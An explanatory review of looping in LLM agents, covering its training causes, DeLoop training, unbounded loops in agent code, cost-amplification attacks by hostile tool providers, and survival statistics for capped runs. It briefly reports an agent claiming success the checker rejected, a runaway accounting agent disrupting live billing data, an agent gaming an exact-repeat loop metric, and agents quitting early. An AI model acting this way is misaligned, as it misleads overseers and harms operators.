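Risk aversion explains an agent that won't try anything new, but the Nemotron agent kept trying new searches, and a debugging agent may go through a whole repair before returning to where it began. Pipis and colleagues found a separate mechanism that resembles this behavior more closely.

They changed the example walks so that a walker at the junction picks any of the five paths with equal probability, follows it to the end and returns to the start if it has missed the goal. This left nothing hard to learn. The trained model gave each path close to the correct 20% probability, but it had slight preferences that tended to persist, and it ranked the same path first on 80% of consecutive visits. At temperature zero, a slight preference decides the choice, so the model repeatedly went down the same dead end. It reached the goal in only 44% of cases and visited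 its most frequent path about twelve times on average.

OpenThinker3-1.5B fell into the same kind of loop on one of the contest problems. Several times, it made the same error, ran into a contradiction and started again.

A small change to the training data removed the problem. When the example walks were slightly biased toward paths not yet tried, the model at temperature zero never visited a path twice and always found the goal. It is unknown whether the same change would work for debugging, because it is much harder to tell whether a repair has already been tried.

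### How repetition feeds on itself

The frozen-history tests in *MIRAGE-Bench* did not establish whether the repetition in a transcript itself makes further repetition more likely. Pipis and colleagues tested this directly on the artificial map by replacing one in a thousand training examples with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. At the beginning of a run, the resulting model behaved much like the earlier one. But once it began to loop, its probability of jumping back to the start rose with each repetition and approached 1. Without these looping examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

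Repetition can therefore sustain itself, but in this experiment it did so only because the training data contained a few endless loops. Ordinary training text may well contain similar passages. Real reasoning models also became more confident in the repeated text as a loop went on.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues found a related change in agents that use tools. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, they used token probabilities to measure how varied an agent's likely next actions were. In runs that later looped, this variety began to shrink tens to hundreds of rounds before the first repetition, so repetition in the transcript can't be the only thing that narrows an agent's choices.

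A record of past actions can also prevent a loop. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues took 300 points from real runs and asked the model for its next action, once with its latest tool call and the result in the history and once with both deleted. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. This is consistent with the map experiment, because the agent can tell from a single record that the work is done, while twenty identical records look like a pattern to continue.

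Harnesses can cause loops by trimming the history. Chen and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of coding puzzles that agents solve through a series of tool calls. With the full history, 29.0% of its runs contained at least one exact repeat. When the harness replaced older messages with a summary, the share rose to 57.3%. Summaries that listed every past call did little better, so some of the repetition must come from the model failing to use a record it has.

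### What a higher temperature can do

If a model loops because it always takes the most likely step, more randomness should help, and many developers recommend a fairly high temperature for this reason. In Pipis and colleagues' tests, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. The benefit depended on the size of the underlying error. When the model only slightly preferred some equally good paths over others, a higher temperature raised its success rate from 44% to about 99%, and its walks were as short as a perfect learner's.

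When the model had not learned the right choice at the junction, randomness got it moving, but not efficiently. In a version of the task whose example walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal within its limit only 72% of the time. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard temperature as a stopgap. Even if an evaluator sees no verbatim repetition at high temperature, the runs may still be nearly three times as long as necessary.

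The evidence from agents is mixed. Duan and colleagues adjusted the temperature during the run and reduced looping from 26.7% to 22.9% in one model and from 13.7% to 8.2% in another. Chen and colleagues raised the temperature from zero to 0.7 for the whole run, and the share of CodeGym runs with an exact repeat rose from 57.3% to 63.3%. The runs also became slightly longer, which gave the agent more chances to repeat a call. The agent solved more tasks, 29.3% compared with 25.1%, but that difference could be due to chance.

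Random sampling can even keep a loop going. In two of the ten runaway runs that NVIDIA examined, the end-of-reasoning marker was at one point the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.871 in one of them, but the model sampled a different token and the loop continued.

### Turning repeats into training data

If looping comes from errors in learning, more training is the natural remedy. The SWE-Gym models looped less on some tasks after training on successful runs, but someone first had to collect those runs and check that they had succeeded. DeLoop trains on the loops instead, which doesn't require checking whether a run succeeded.

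Chen and colleagues formalise the rule for repeats described earlier by giving each step *t* a signature. It combines the tool call *a*ₜ, after a function κ has removed differences in spacing and in the order of arguments, with the result *o*ₜ:

*x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ)

Step *t* is a repeat if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. The two steps can be far apart, and a single repeat makes the whole run a looping run. But the results must match to the last byte. Many test programs print how long they took, so an agent that reruns a failing test may get "1 failed in 0.42s" and then "1 failed in 0.43s", in which case the rerun is not a repeat.

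Each repeat becomes the bad example in a training pair, and the good example is the first later action in the same run that is neither a repeat nor the same call. If no such action follows, there is no pair. In the server puzzle described earlier, the repeated search is the bad example and marking the server as visited is the good one. Nobody has to judge whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed.

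Training then uses a standard method, direct preference optimization, to minimise

−log σ( β × [ log(π(*good*)/π₀(*good*)) − log(π(*bad*)/π₀(*bad*)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, and π₀ is the probability from the original model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the original. The value falls when the good action becomes more likely relative to the bad one. This can happen even if both become less likely, as long as the bad one drops further.

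The table shows results on 300 CodeGym tasks that Chen and colleagues kept out of training. Agents had at most 30 rounds, and the harness summarised long histories.

| Model | Runs with a repeat | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

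Unlike blocking repeated calls, training changed what the agents tried to do. When the harness blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks. After DeLoop training, it did so in 13.6%.

The effect on success differs by model. In separate tests of the untrained Qwen3-14B, 70.8% of runs with a repeat failed, compared with 47.7% of those without. If every run that stopped looping had failed at the lower rate, success would have risen by about 7.1 percentage points, close to the actual rise of 7.2. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives a gain of 8.8 points, but the actual gain was only 0.8. For the smaller model, repetition seems to have been mostly a symptom rather than a cause of failure, as it was in the SWE-smith experiment. The close match for the 14B model may be partly luck.

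### What training has not been shown to cure

A lower loop rate can mean that the agent has learned to recover or that it stops sooner. Chen and colleagues checked this by stopping Qwen3-8B at 250 points where it had originally repeated itself and prompting it for its next action. After training, it repeated the call in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%. It took the action that had originally broken the loop about as often as before (19.2% of cases, compared with 20.8%), but it declared the task finished in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. With a higher learning rate, repeats fell to 0.7% of runs, but the agent stopped after 1.6 steps on average and solved only 19.3% of the tasks.

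The benefit also carries over unevenly to other kinds of work. Chen and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen3-8B with additional pairs from other environments. On a web research test, looping runs fell from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science class, 83.5% of runs still looped, down from 96.5%, and the success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

DeLoop's largest gap is that it misses semantic loops. It finds only exact repeats, so it would count the three bank searches at the start of this section as three new steps because their search terms differ. An agent could in principle learn to vary its wording while pursuing the same idea, and its measured loop rate would still improve. Qwen3-8B has little room to do this in runs of fewer than five steps, but the larger models' runs are longer. Loosening the rule is not an easy fix, since Qwen3-8B's success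 rate dropped to 20.0% when Chen and colleagues also treated nearly identical results as repeats while collecting the training pairs.

NVIDIA's result is better evidence that training can reduce semantic loops, because its researchers read the reasoning instead of comparing commands. But the evidence that training nearly eliminated these loops comes from one customer-service test. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out technical tasks on a command line, about 4.5% of the finished model's evaluation runs were still runaways, using roughly 700,000 tokens each.

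## Unbounded loops in deployed agent software

In less than an hour, an accounting agent at a global financial-services company called paid APIs more than 15,000 times, which cost the company about $50,000. Churchill (2026) describes the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* and credits it to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

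The company had deployed the agent to reconcile irregular entries in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, which normally marks missing data, and the tool it called to format the record failed. It then kept trying to correct the record, making more paid calls each time. Nobody had attacked the agent. Because it could write directly to the billing databases, it also disrupted live business transactions before anyone caught it.

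Churchill's account doesn't name the company, the model or the framework. It also leaves out when the incident happened, which services received the calls and whether the harness had any cap.

The figures work out to roughly $3.33 per call and more than four calls per second. A single model working one round at a time could hardly keep up that pace, since each response normally takes seconds. Probably either the agent made many calls in parallel or code around the model made most of them. In either case, a round cap might have taken effect late, whereas a $100 cap on the run would have stopped it after about 30 calls, or about seven seconds.

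Churchill recommends checking a total budget and a rate limit before every paid call, because a spending alert arrives after the money is spent. An agent that meets an error it can't resolve should also stop and hand the problem to a person. A budget alone would not have protected the transactions, since even thirty calls can damage live data. To protect them, Churchill recommends narrower permissions, so that the agent can only propose corrections.

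Loops like those in Nemotron 3.5 begin in the model's reasoning, but the surrounding program determines whether they can continue indefinitely. That program can also contain its own loops.

### A planner that retries until its output parses

LiteRAG, an open-source agent project, contains a planner that asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it gets a usable one. A simplified version looks like this:

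```
success = False
while not success:
    reply = ask_model("Write a plan for this question: ...")
    try:
        plan = parse(reply)
        success = is_acceptable(plan)
    except ParseError:
        pass
```

The program needs the plan in a fixed format. If the reply lacks a bracket, `parse` raises an error, `pass` discards the error, `success` remains false and the program calls the model again. The program also calls the model again if the plan parses but the program rejects it, and it doesn't count the attempts in either case.

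Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the problem. If 95% of replies were usable and each attempt were independent, the planner would need more than four calls only once in 160,000 uses. But attempts at the same question are not independent, and an unusual question may lead the model to write a malformed plan every time, so that the loop never ends. The risk is greater at temperature zero, where the same prompt produces nearly the same reply.

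A round cap elsewhere in the harness may not help either. If the planner runs inside a single round, the round counter stays at 1 while the planner calls the model thousands of times. Limiting the planner to five attempts would bound the loop, provided the program then reports a failure instead of restarting the planner.

### How IAL-Scan searches for missing bounds

The LiteRAG case comes from *When Agents Do Not Stop*, which introduces IAL-Scan, a program that searches agent code for such loops without running it. The paper calls the fault an *infinite agentic loop*, a path in the agent's code that leads back to its own start, triggers model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps on each pass, and has no effective stopping condition. "Infinite" means that the code permits the loop to run forever, so a loop that has always ended so far still qualifies if only the model's output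 ended it.

Popular frameworks offer caps, such as a maximum number of turns in the OpenAI Agents SDK, but developers may leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. For example, an agent might be capped at ten turns per run while an outer loop reruns it until a second model approves the result. The cap limits the length of each run but not the number of runs.

To find these cases, IAL-Scan first translates a project's Python files into a common set of facts. These record where the code repeats, calls a model or tool, adds to stored data such as the conversation, sets a limit, or can exit. Much of the repetition in agent software isn't written as a loop. A developer may register a tool in one file for the framework to call later, or declare that one workflow step leads back to another. IAL-Scan fills in these connections using built-in descriptions of how eight frameworks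 behave.

It then builds a directed graph. The nodes include the points that control repetition, the costly calls and the places where stored data grows, and an arrow means that execution can pass from one node to another. For the planner, the important part is short:

```
loop (while not success)  →  model call  →  back to the loop
```

IAL-Scan looks for groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other, since execution can loop within such a group. It ignores exits and limits during this search. It keeps only groups that the agent can reach and that contain agent actions, a costly call or growing data. It discards harmless patterns, such as code that reads a long list page by page.

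IAL-Scan next checks whether anything reliably stops the loop. It determines what controls each further pass, which may be a fixed count, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or some outside state. The planner's exit depends on the model's reply, so it doesn't count as a bound. IAL-Scan then looks for a retry limit, timeout or similar cap, and checks whether it applies to the loop itself or to something that contains the whole loop. A cap on only part of the path isn't enough. The planner has no cap, so IAL-Scan flags it.

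Finally, a language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reads excerpts of the doubtful cases. It can remove false alarms but can't add new cases. IAL-Scan accepts a removal only if the excerpt supports the reason the model gives.

### Sixty-eight loops in 47 projects

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The code analysis flagged 340 possible loops, and the language model narrowed these to 74. Two researchers then read each case independently and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those scanned. The other six cases had an effective limit that was hard to detect from the code, such as a counter outside the loop body.

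| What repeats without an effective bound | Loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between several agents | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow steps | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Nested runs, delegation and evaluation | 5 | 4 |

One of the confirmed loops is in NVIDIA's sample code for a virtual assistant. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on retries. Repeated reminders would eventually overflow the context window, but that is a poor substitute for a cap. If the conversation starts at 8,000 tokens and each reminder adds 10, a 128,000-token window allows 12,000 retries, during which the model processes about 800 million tokens.

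Code can also contain an exit that doesn't end the outer loop. In the open-source project Bisheng, a `break` statement that appears to stop a series of web searches ends only an inner loop, which goes through the tool calls in one reply. The outer loop keeps calling the model for as long as the model requests tools.

### What the code does not reveal

The study found that 47 projects depend on a model, a tool or some other outside condition to end a loop. It confirmed these loops by reading code, not by triggering them, so the results don't show how often any of them has run away.

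The true number of affected projects is probably higher. Two other methods, which used a language model to find the loops directly, missed many of the 68 but found 7 that IAL-Scan had overlooked. These methods covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already flagged something, so the other 6,285 had no second check. The filtering step was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same 264 projects. The search excluded projects in other languages or built on other frameworks.

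Static analysis, which examines code without running it, also can't find a semantic loop inside a properly capped run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* explicitly excludes these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 spent its 30 minutes on the Kvrocks bug in a harness with a working time limit, so IAL-Scan would find nothing to report in that harness's code. A limit may also look sound in the code or configuration but have no effect when the program runs.

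### Limits that exist only on paper

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a harness in which a worker agent attempts a task, a separate checker that the agent can't modify judges the result, and a configuration file sets the budget. They supply it with 69 ready-made loops. Six times, they discovered that they had declared a limit in their own work that nothing enforced, including an assumption in one of the paper's mathematical claims.

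The harness's time limit looked correct but failed. It was meant to reserve time for a stopped agent to write a handover note, so with a limit of 600 seconds and a reserve of 60, ordinary work should have stopped after 540 seconds. But the shipped code compared the elapsed time with the full limit instead of the shorter working limit. It also calculated the remaining time only once, at setup, and gave every attempt that same allowance. An attempt could therefore start after 590 seconds, receive another 540 and run until second 1,130.

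A run can exceed even the corrected limit. The harness lets a check finish, because an incomplete check yields no verdict, and by default it allows the checker as much time as the whole run. A run with a 600-second limit can therefore last up to 1,200 seconds.

If a limit isn't enforced, it can also be too low without anyone noticing. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed sixteen runs in which the agent succeeded on its first attempt, and these took between 24 and 271 seconds. A hypothetical configuration that allows ten attempts but only 60 seconds in total would have stopped six of the sixteen before they finished. If a developer later fixes the enforcement without changing the limit, it will stop runs that would have succeeded.

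Retry limits in different parts of a workflow can undermine one another. Suppose a testing step can send faulty code back to the coding step. The harness has to restore the coding step's attempts, or the step could do nothing with the returned work. But if the limit on such repairs also belongs to each step separately, two steps can send work back and forth forever while both counters still show credit. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this with a single repair limit *R* for the whole workflow, which no step can reset. If the steps may make *m*₁, *m*₂, ..., *m*ₙ attempts per pass, the total can't exceed

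(1 + *R*) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + ... + *m*ₙ).

Three steps with four attempts each and two repairs allow at most 36 attempts in total, which an operator can calculate before the run starts.

The repair count must also survive a crash. A counter in memory returns to zero when the program restarts, so the harness reads the count from its saved log. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed this safeguard to check whether their tests would detect the change, the test run never finished.

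Some retries cannot succeed, and a cap only limits their number. Suppose a check stops because a file won't parse. The harness reports the problem and allows another attempt if the agent was supposed to write that file. It stops the run if the file is part of the checker's reference data, which the agent may not change. Developers decide before the run which files belong to the agent and which belong to the checker. A similar rule might have stopped the accounting agent at its first formatting error, but only if someone had decided in advance that repairing corrupted records was not its job.

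A working cap can make a fault in the harness look like a weak agent. In an early version of the sixteen-run test, agents from three providers succeeded on their first attempt at every task, while a fourth provider's agent hit the cap of four attempts every time. The harness had not given that agent permission to write files, and the agent used its own folder, which the checker never read. The agent reported success, but the checker correctly rejected the unchanged workspace. In the final test, all sixteen runs succeeded on the first attempt. Counting the earlier capped runs as ordinary failures would have meant blaming the model for a configuration error.

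Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only one framework, so the six unenforced limits they found don't show how common the fault is in others. IAL-Scan's results come from a much larger sample, but they mostly concern cases where developers never set a limit.

### Loops as denial of service

Outsiders can trigger an unbounded loop by accident or exploit one deliberately. Every extra pass costs the operator money and occupies a model that other users may need. Of the 68 loops in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, 65 could exhaust a budget, and the same number could make the model unavailable. An attacker doesn't need access to the code to exploit a loop, because agents read documents, web pages and bug reports that outsiders write.

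*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) measured how much a hostile tool provider can raise an agent's costs. In the worst case, a single request cost 658 times as much as usual, and the attack could generate more than 60,000 tokens. The agents still completed their tasks correctly, so an operator who checked only the results would not have noticed the attack. The experiments used simulated tool responses and simple tasks that required one tool, so the effect in real deployments may differ. Such tasks cost little to begin with, which probably contributed to the large multiple. The experiments don't show that the attack made runs continue indefinitely.

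*OverServe* (2026) reports a smaller effect in attacks on agents that work with commercial online software. In each of two runs, the agent made 42 calls, 38 of them to check a status. The reported amplification of 8.4 times implies that the agent would normally have needed about five calls.

Per-run caps limit the damage from such attacks but don't necessarily stop them. A run of 42 rounds would fit within the cap of 48 model requests that Zhu and colleagues set in *AGIBenchmark*, and a cap low enough to stop it would also cut off legitimate work. A rule against repeated calls could also block legitimate status checks. An attacker can start many runs that each stay under the cap, so an operator needs a budget across runs too. *Beyond Max Tokens* recommends monitoring the whole workflow and comparing it with normal behavior. By that standard, a task that usually takes five calls and suddenly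 takes 42 is suspicious even if it is still under the cap.

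## What a round cap does to the distribution of run lengths

A round cap limits how long a stuck agent can run, but it also hides how long the stopped runs would have lasted. Let *T* be the round at which a run would end by itself and *C* the round cap. The evaluator sees only min(*T*, *C*) and whether the run hit the cap. If it did, the run's length is a *censored observation*, meaning the evaluator knows only that *T* exceeds *C*.

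Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks:

- 80 runs end at round 20, and 60 of them succeed.
- 15 runs end at round 60, and 3 of them succeed.
- 5 runs never end.

A cap of 100 rounds stops only the five runaway runs, while a cap of 50 also stops the fifteen slow ones. The evaluator can exclude the capped runs or count each as a failure of length *C*, where *C* is the cap.

| Cap | Capped runs | Mean rounds | Median rounds | Success rate |
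|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | excluded | 26.3 | 20 | 66.3% |
| 100 | counted | 30 | 20 | 63% |
| 50 | excluded | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| 50 | counted | 26 | 20 | 60% |

With a cap of 50, for example, excluding the capped runs leaves the 80 short runs, of which 60 succeeded. Counting each capped run as 50 rounds keeps all 100 runs and gives a mean of (80 × 20 + 20 × 50) / 100 = 26 rounds.

The agent succeeds in three fewer runs under the tighter cap. The success rate falls from 63% to 60% if capped runs count as failures, but rises from 66.3% to 75% if they are excluded. If the files left by the 20 runs that hit the tighter cap are scored instead, the rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of those runs had already produced a working repair.

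### How exclusion can reverse a ranking

Now suppose a second agent always stops at round 20 and succeeds on 68% of tasks. With a cap of 50, it scores lower than the first agent (68% to 75%) if we exclude capped runs, but higher (68% to 60%) if we count them as failures. With a cap of 100, it scores higher either way. The second agent is the better one here, because the first never solves more than 63 of the 100 tasks, however long it runs.

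Exclusion gets this wrong because it answers a different question. It estimates the success rate and the mean length *given that* a run ends by round *C*:

P(success | *T* ≤ *C*) and E[*T* | *T* ≤ *C*].

The cap therefore affects which runs the statistics describe. Excluding capped runs amounts to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the finished ones. With a cap of 50 rounds, this adds 15 successes for the 20 capped runs, for a total of 75 successes, when those runs would have produced three if left to run.

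Excluding capped runs can even make an agent look faster when it has become slower. If the fifteen slow runs took 110 rounds instead of 60, a cap of 100 would stop them too. If capped runs are excluded, the mean would then fall from 26.3 rounds to 20 and the success rate would rise from 66.3% to 75%. If they are counted, the mean would rise from 30 to 36 and the success rate would fall from 63% to 60%.

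Readers can correct for the exclusion of capped runs only if a study reports what share of runs hit the cap. In the example, 80% of runs finish within 50 rounds, so the success rate over all runs is 0.80 × 75% = 60%, and the mean run length is 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 50 = 26 rounds. The same caution applies to the DDBench run lengths, which cover only runs that ended in a submission.

### The mean up to the cap

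If capped runs are counted as length *C*, the average run length estimates the *restricted mean*, E[min(*T*, *C*)]. This is the average number of rounds a run uses when the harness stops any run that reaches round *C*.

The restricted mean is also the area under the *survival curve*, *S*(*t*), which gives the share of runs still going after round *t*. Every run uses a first round. It uses a second only if it is still going after round 1, a third only if it is still going after round 2, and so on up to the cap. Adding up these shares gives

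E[min(*T*, *C*)] = *S*(0) + *S*(1) + ... + *S*(*C* − 1).

In the example, the curve is at 1 for the first 20 rounds, 0.20 for the next 40 and 0.05 after that. The means in the table are the areas under this curve, which are 20 × 1 + 30 × 0.20 = 26 up to round 50 and 20 × 1 + 40 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.05 = 30 up to round 100.

The method comes from medical statistics, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends. *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) describes the restricted mean as average survival up to a specified time and proposes it for designing and analysing trials.

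The ordinary mean, E[*T*], is the area under the whole curve. In the example, that area is infinite because the curve never falls below 0.05. For any cap above 60, the restricted mean is 25 + 0.05 × *C*, which gives 75 rounds for a cap of 1,000 and 525 for a cap of 10,000. Raising the cap never brings the restricted mean closer to a true average, because no finite average exists. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* states that, in general, the full mean can be estimated without extrapolation only if the survival curve reaches zero during the observation period, which a single capped run prevents.

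The restricted mean depends on the cap, so a figure such as "30 rounds on average" is incomplete without it. The ranking of two agents can also reverse when the cap changes. With a cap of 50, an agent that always ends at round 28 uses more rounds on average than the first agent (28 compared with 26), but with a cap of 100 it uses fewer (28 compared with 30). *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* warns of the same reversal in trials where the survival curves of two treatments cross.

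### What the Kaplan-Meier curve can recover

If every run has the same cap, the evaluator can read the survival curve directly from the counts. But caps sometimes differ within a study, for instance because someone raised the limit halfway through. The Kaplan-Meier estimator combines such runs. For each round *r*, let *n*ᵣ be the number of runs that reach the round and are still under observation, and *d*ᵣ the number that end by themselves in it. The estimate is the product

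*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × ... × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ).

Suppose the evaluator repeats the example, running 100 tasks with a cap of 50 and another 100 from the same mix with a cap of 100. At round 20, 160 of the 200 runs end, so the first factor below 1 is 0.20. At round 50, the lower cap stops 20 of the remaining 40. At round 60, 15 of the 20 runs still under observation end, so the next factor is 0.25. The estimated share of runs that last beyond round 60 is 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, which is correct.

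Simpler methods give the wrong figure here. Leaving out the 20 runs stopped at round 50 gives 5 out of 180, or 2.8%. Assuming they were still running after round 60 gives 25 out of 200, or 12.5%. Kaplan-Meier avoids both errors by counting each run only for the rounds the evaluator observed.

The curve doesn't show what happens beyond the largest cap. If all runs have a cap of 50, it ends at 0.20. The remaining 20 runs might all end in round 51, which would make the true mean 26.2, or they might never end, which would make it infinite. The data fit both cases equally well. Choosing between them requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, and a few runaway loops can make any such assumption badly wrong.

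When the event of interest is success, treating runs that end in a wrong answer as censored can also make the method overstate the success rate, because it treats an agent that has submitted a wrong repair as if it might still succeed. In the example with a cap of 100, this gives a factor of 0.40 at round 20 and 17/20 = 0.85 at round 60, so the apparent success rate is 1 − 0.40 × 0.85 = 66%. Dividing the successes by all runs started gives the true rate of 63%.

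Survival analysis has already been applied to LLM agents, though not always to study loops. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used it on 84,540 runs of a game in which an agent could take one marshmallow at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for two. The agent waited until the end in 82% of runs, so the survival curve never fell to one half and the median waiting time was beyond the game's 20 steps. The restricted mean could still be calculated, and was 16.47 steps.

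### Why a fixed cap is different from a stall rule

These estimates rely on the cap being independent of how a run is going. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) state this as two conditions in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. First, for a given task, the stopping point must be independent of the point at which the outcome would have become clear. Second, given the run up to the stop, the fact that it stopped there must carry no further information about whether it would have succeeded.

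A round cap fixed in advance meets both conditions, since it stops every unfinished run at the same round, whether the agent is stuck or about to fix the bug. This makes the censoring benign, but the capped runs can still differ from the finished ones, and in the example they are far less likely to succeed.

A stall rule, which stops a run because it seems to make no progress, violates the first condition. Suppose the rule checks the 20 remaining runs at round 30. It stops the five runaway runs and ten slow runs that would have failed. The other five slow runs all end at round 60, and three of them succeed.

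If the evaluator treats the 15 stopped runs as ordinary censored observations, the Kaplan-Meier curve drops to zero at round 60, as if no run would last longer, although 5% never end. The estimated success rate is also too high. Three of the five remaining runs succeeded, so the evaluator would expect 60% of all 20 to succeed, for a total of 72 successes instead of 63. The method assumes that the remaining runs are typical of the stopped ones, but the rule kept them because they looked better.

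An evaluator can treat the stall rule as part of the agent and count the stopped runs as failures. The resulting 63% success rate correctly describes an agent with that rule. The harm comes from using that rate to infer how the agent would have done without the rule.

To find that out, the evaluator needs to know how likely the rule was to stop each run. Raghu and colleagues suggest methods such as *inverse-probability weighting*, in which runs that continue also represent similar runs that stopped. This works only if some of the similar runs continue. The evaluator can ensure this by letting a random fifth of the flagged runs go on and counting each of them five times. Of the 15 flagged runs in the example, three would continue, on average one runaway and two slow failures. Counting each five times gives five runaways and ten slow failures, which matches the actual numbers among the flagged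 runs.

Even a cap fixed in advance can cause problems if it limits one quantity and the evaluator measures another. A 30-minute time limit may stop one run at round 40 and another at round 400. If stuck agents also tend to start slow test suites, the number of rounds they get depends on how stuck they are. It is therefore safest to measure run length in the same unit as the cap. An agent that can see its remaining budget may also work differently under a tighter cap, so that *T* changes with *C*.

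### A shopping test in which almost half the runs hit the cap

Raghu and colleagues ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online store. Of 500 runs, 192 ended because the harness could not parse the agent's output. They excluded these runs because malformed output comes from the agent itself and probably goes together with failure, so it doesn't count as benign censoring. Excluding them is reasonable for studying the effect of the cap, but an evaluator measuring the agent's overall success rate should count them as failures.

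Of the other 308 runs, 163 finished and 145 reached the cap of 30 steps. The finished runs averaged 9.88 steps. Counting the capped runs as 30 steps each nearly doubles the mean, to (163 × 9.88 + 145 × 30) / 308, or about 19.4 steps.

The study mainly examines how to grade an agent's forecasts of its own success. Throughout a run, the agent states a probability that it will succeed, and the evaluator later compares these forecasts with the outcome. If the cap stops the run, the outcome is missing. The exact solution is to grade the forecast against the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued, which the evaluator can estimate by continuing many times from the same point. In the earlier example, with a cap of 50, that chance averages 3/20, or 15%. When no estimate is available, Raghu and colleagues set the chance to zero, which counts the run as a failure.

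On WebShop, including the capped runs changed the forecasts' grades substantially. Each grade is the logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome, so zero is perfect and more negative is worse. For the agent's stated confidence, adjusted beforehand to match observed success rates, the average grade was −0.816 on finished runs only and −0.657 with the capped runs included. The average improved because capped runs count as failures, and the adjusted confidence was low enough to earn good grades on them. The agent had not become better at forecasting. Another forecast, based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, was overconfident, and its grade fell by 2.07 when the capped runs were included. Grading only finished runs would have missed most of that overconfidence.

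### When capped runs are rare

A cap does little damage if almost every run ends well before it. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research*, built an agent called JAM that answers questions by searching through long stored histories. It stops when it judges that it has enough evidence, or after 20 rounds. The paper counts capped questions as 20 rounds and reports how many there were:

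| Benchmark | Mean rounds | Median | 90th percentile | Stopped within 5 rounds | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 3.16 | 3 | 4 | 95.58% | 0% |
| LongMemEval | 3.82 | 3 | 6 | 82.80% | 0.40% |
| NarrativeQA | 3.92 | 3 | 8 | 84.00% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 7.11 | 6 | 14 | 43.83% | 4.70% |

No question on LoCoMo or NarrativeQA reached the cap unfinished, so the survival curve falls to zero and the reported mean is the ordinary mean. The HotpotQA mean of 7.11 rounds is a restricted mean, which counts the 4.7% of questions that were capped as 20 rounds each. Excluding those questions would lower it to (7.11 − 0.047 × 20) / 0.953, or about 6.5 rounds. The difference is small because the cap is low and few questions reach it.

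A lower cap would affect the four benchmarks differently. If JAM had to stop after five rounds and otherwise behaved the same, the cap would cut off about 4% of the questions on LoCoMo and 56% on HotpotQA. Excluding those questions would leave LoCoMo almost intact but remove most of HotpotQA, including the questions that take the most searching.

When JAM runs out of rounds, it builds an answer from the evidence it has collected, and the scorer grades that answer like any other. A capped question can therefore be marked correct, and the cap censors only the length of the run, not its outcome. This works because a partial search can still support a complete answer, whereas a partial bug fix often fails every test.

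### When almost half the conversations end at the cap

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents. In one part of the benchmark, Pathfinding, an agent with a map guides a simulated pedestrian by telephone to an entrance in an unfamiliar street grid. The agent can't see which way the pedestrian is facing. Each conversation is capped at 20 simulated minutes (6,000 ticks of a fifth of a second). Of 450 conversations, 215 ended at the cap.

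Half of the conversations simulated poor telephone audio. In these 225 conversations, the pedestrian reached the destination 115 times, or 51%. Of the 110 failures, 104 ended at the cap and six at a wrong destination. Leaving out the 104 capped conversations would raise the arrival rate from 51% to 95%.

Excluding capped conversations would also hide most of the difference between agents. GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini got the pedestrian to the destination in 14 of 45 conversations with poor audio, and all of its failures were conversations that ran out of time. Its score would therefore rise to 100%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, which succeeded in 44 of 45, could at best tie with it.

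Bhosale and colleagues conclude that time, rather than accuracy, limits the agents in this test. They treat every score of zero as a lower bound, since an agent that did not arrive in 20 minutes might have arrived in 30. That is right if the question is whether an agent could ever complete the task, but zero is a complete measurement of whether it can do so within 20 minutes, which a pedestrian might well care about more.

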